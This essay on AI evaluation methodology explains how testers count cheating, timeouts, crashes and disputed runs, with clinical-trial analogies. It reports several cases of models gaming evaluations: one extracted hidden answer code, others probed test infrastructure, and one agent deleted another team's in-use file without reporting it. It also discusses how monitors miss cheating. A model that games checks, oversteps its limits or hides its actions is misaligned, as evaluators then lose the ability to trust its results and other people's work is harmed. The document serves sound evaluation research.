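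The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task did not allow. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) normally marks such attempts as failures, but it also published results for two other ways of counting them.

| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
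|---|---|---|
| Failures (standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Dropping the doubtful runs changed the result by less than one percentage point in the storage example, but here it multiplied the estimate by six. This was partly because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

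The standard rule is sensible in one respect, because a model that copied the answer has not shown that it can do the task. But under this rule, a model that could have solved a ten-hour task honestly and took a shortcut instead gets the same mark as a model that had no idea how to begin. The 11.3-hour figure may therefore be too low, which matters because METR was checking for dangerous ability. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others.

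METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat. If so, different wording could change a model's measured time horizon even if its ability stayed the same.

METR doesn't say in its account of this test how it scores a run that uses up its time or tokens without cheating. This matters more for longer tasks, because their results depend more on how much time and how many tokens the tester allows. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in a later METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

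Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode found a similar gap in tests of hacking skill. In Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, 22 models each attempted 23 tasks under three sets of instructions, and Dreadnode audited all 1,518 runs individually. With the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. If nobody can tell which of the cheated passes a model could have earned honestly, those two figures are bounds on its honest pass rate. (The upper one could be higher still if some models cheated, failed, and would have succeeded by honest work.)

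When the instructions warned models that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's own infrastructure.

### What Inspect does by default

AISI created Inspect, open-source software that many testers use to run and score evaluations. Its documentation treats crashes and limits as different events.

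By default, Inspect stops the whole evaluation if a run crashes with an error. The tester can instead set it to retry the run, or to continue despite a certain number or share of errors. If it continues, it leaves the crashed runs unscored and displays a warning, so the published rate covers only the other runs. In the example of 100 runs, this gives a rate of 5.9%.

If a run reaches a limit, Inspect ends it, scores whatever the agent has done so far, and notes in the log which limit was reached. A scoring program that checks for a correct answer will usually find none and record a failure. One that checks for violations will record the run as clean unless it finds a violation in the work done before the cutoff. For someone testing whether a model is dangerous, both results err toward making the model look safe, even if nobody at AISI or the testing company chose that policy. The tester can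 correct this by writing a scoring program that reads the note about the limit and returns "unresolved".

Inspect also offers two ways to measure time. One counts all elapsed time, and the other leaves out delays such as waiting for overloaded servers. The second is fairer to the agent and makes timeouts easier to interpret, because fewer of them will be due to heavy load at the model's provider.

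### Gray Swan's tracker of cheating

The security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests on 1 December 2026. One test covers reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly or crosses a boundary to finish it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

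Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines a model's score as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The tracker's main page doesn't state how runs that time out or crash affect that share, or who settles disagreements between graders about whether an action was cheating.

This omission doesn't matter for the largest differences. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%, and no plausible number of timeouts would close that gap. But GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, cheated in 1.1%. If one in 200 of Astra's runs had timed out and none of Sol's had, counting timeouts as cheating would raise Astra's rate above Sol's.

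Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. An interval like this normally reflects the limited amount of testing, not the extra uncertainty from unfinished runs, which has to be reported separately.

### When graders disagree

Graders could disagree about the agent that deleted the other team's file. One might call the deletion a violation because the file was in use. Another might call it a mistake because the agent had been asked to free up space and nobody had told it which files mattered. A third might want to know whether the agent had checked before deleting the file.

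Automated graders are of limited help here. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting cheating on programming tasks: tests hidden from the agent, a check for edits to the test files, and a language model acting as judge. It verified all three against human review. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little. This result is encouraging for most runs, but it is weak evidence of how well a judge would handle the runs that people dispute.

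AISI has used an automated monitor to look for cheating in large numbers of its test runs. The monitor labels individual actions as well as whole runs, so it could flag a violation in a run that never finished. AISI repeatedly improved the monitor to reduce false accusations and measured how often it missed known examples of cheating. Because the monitor may still miss some cheating, AISI describes its results as lower-bound estimates.

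The US standards agency NIST had people review every case of successful cheating that its software detected. This review removes false accusations but can't add cases the software missed, so it can only lower the count. NIST therefore warns readers to treat its figures as detections, not as absolute claims about any model. Kouremetis reports that NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, while cheated passes made up about 15% of all runs in his own test under ordinary instructions. Missed cases probably explain only part of the difference, because the two studies used different models and data.

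A tester can treat disputed runs like timeouts. In the storage example, if graders split on three of the 80 runs that had seemed clean, the lower bound stays at 5% and the upper bound rises to 23%. A majority vote would give a single figure but hide how close the vote was.

### Patients who leave a trial

Medical researchers have argued for decades about how to count missing results. In trials of stop-smoking treatments, they commonly count anyone they can't reach as still smoking. West and colleagues set out this convention in 2005 as part of the Russell Standard. The reasoning is that people who have gone back to smoking are more likely to avoid the researcher's call.

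Counting missing participants as smokers gives a cautious estimate of how many people quit, but it can make a useless treatment look effective. Suppose each group has 100 people, and 30% quit with or without the treatment. If 10 treated people and 40 untreated people go missing for reasons unrelated to smoking, the researchers will record 27 quitters in the treated group and 18 in the untreated group. The same thing can happen when a tester compares two agents, counts timeouts as failures, and one agent times out more often.

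*Controversy in Counting and Attributing Events in Clinical Trials* (Sackett and Gent, 1979) discusses a case in which the result changed depending on how patients with incomplete follow-up were counted. An early trial compared surgery on the neck arteries with medical care for people at risk of a stroke. Of its 167 patients, 16 had a stroke or died during their first hospital stay, and 15 of those were in the surgical group. One analysis left out these 16 because it covered only patients who were available for follow-up afterwards.

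| | Surgery | Medical care | Chance of a difference this large if surgery had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 16 patients left out | 43 of 79 did badly (54%) | 53 of 72 did badly (74%) | 2% |
| The 16 counted as failures | 58 of 94 did badly (62%) | 54 of 73 did badly (74%) | 9% |

Surgery showed a statistically significant benefit at the usual 5% level in the first analysis but not in the second. The second is clearly the better guide for a patient deciding whether to have the operation, because the first leaves out strokes and deaths, some of which the operation may have caused.

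An agent's test run can crash because of the behavior being tested. An agent that deletes files it was told to leave alone may delete one that the test software needs, which will crash the run. A tester who drops all crashed runs will remove some of the worst violations from the results. Testers therefore have reason to find out why a run crashed before dropping it, and to be suspicious if one model's runs crash much more often than another's on the same machines.

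### What a test report should disclose

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) observes that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built. A reader can't judge such a claim without knowing how many runs lie behind each score and what happened to the ones that didn't finish. For each model, a report should therefore give:

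- the number of runs started, and how many finished, reached a limit, crashed or ended in a dispute
- the limits on time and tokens, and whether time spent waiting for servers counted towards them
- the rule for counting unfinished and disputed runs, and whether the testers chose it before they saw the results
- the rate with all of those runs counted one way, and the rate with all of them counted the other way
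- the evidence or assumption behind any single figure between the two

In the storage test, the agent broke a rule in five of 85 finished runs, and another 15 runs reached the one-hour limit before finishing. The violation rate across all 100 runs is therefore between 5% and 20%. It is 5.9% if the unfinished runs resemble the finished ones, which the testers have not checked.

Choosing the rule in advance matters because a tester who has seen the results can pick the presumption that gives the answer they want. Drug regulators have a similar concern. Under international guidance they agreed in 2019, a company running a trial should define beforehand how it will handle events such as a patient stopping treatment.

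The report should also disclose who could have changed it. METR notes that its account of GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications teams. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information.

Reruns also need to be reported. If a tester repeats every crashed run until it finishes and reports only the last attempt, an agent that crashes the test whenever it deletes the wrong file could end up with a clean record.
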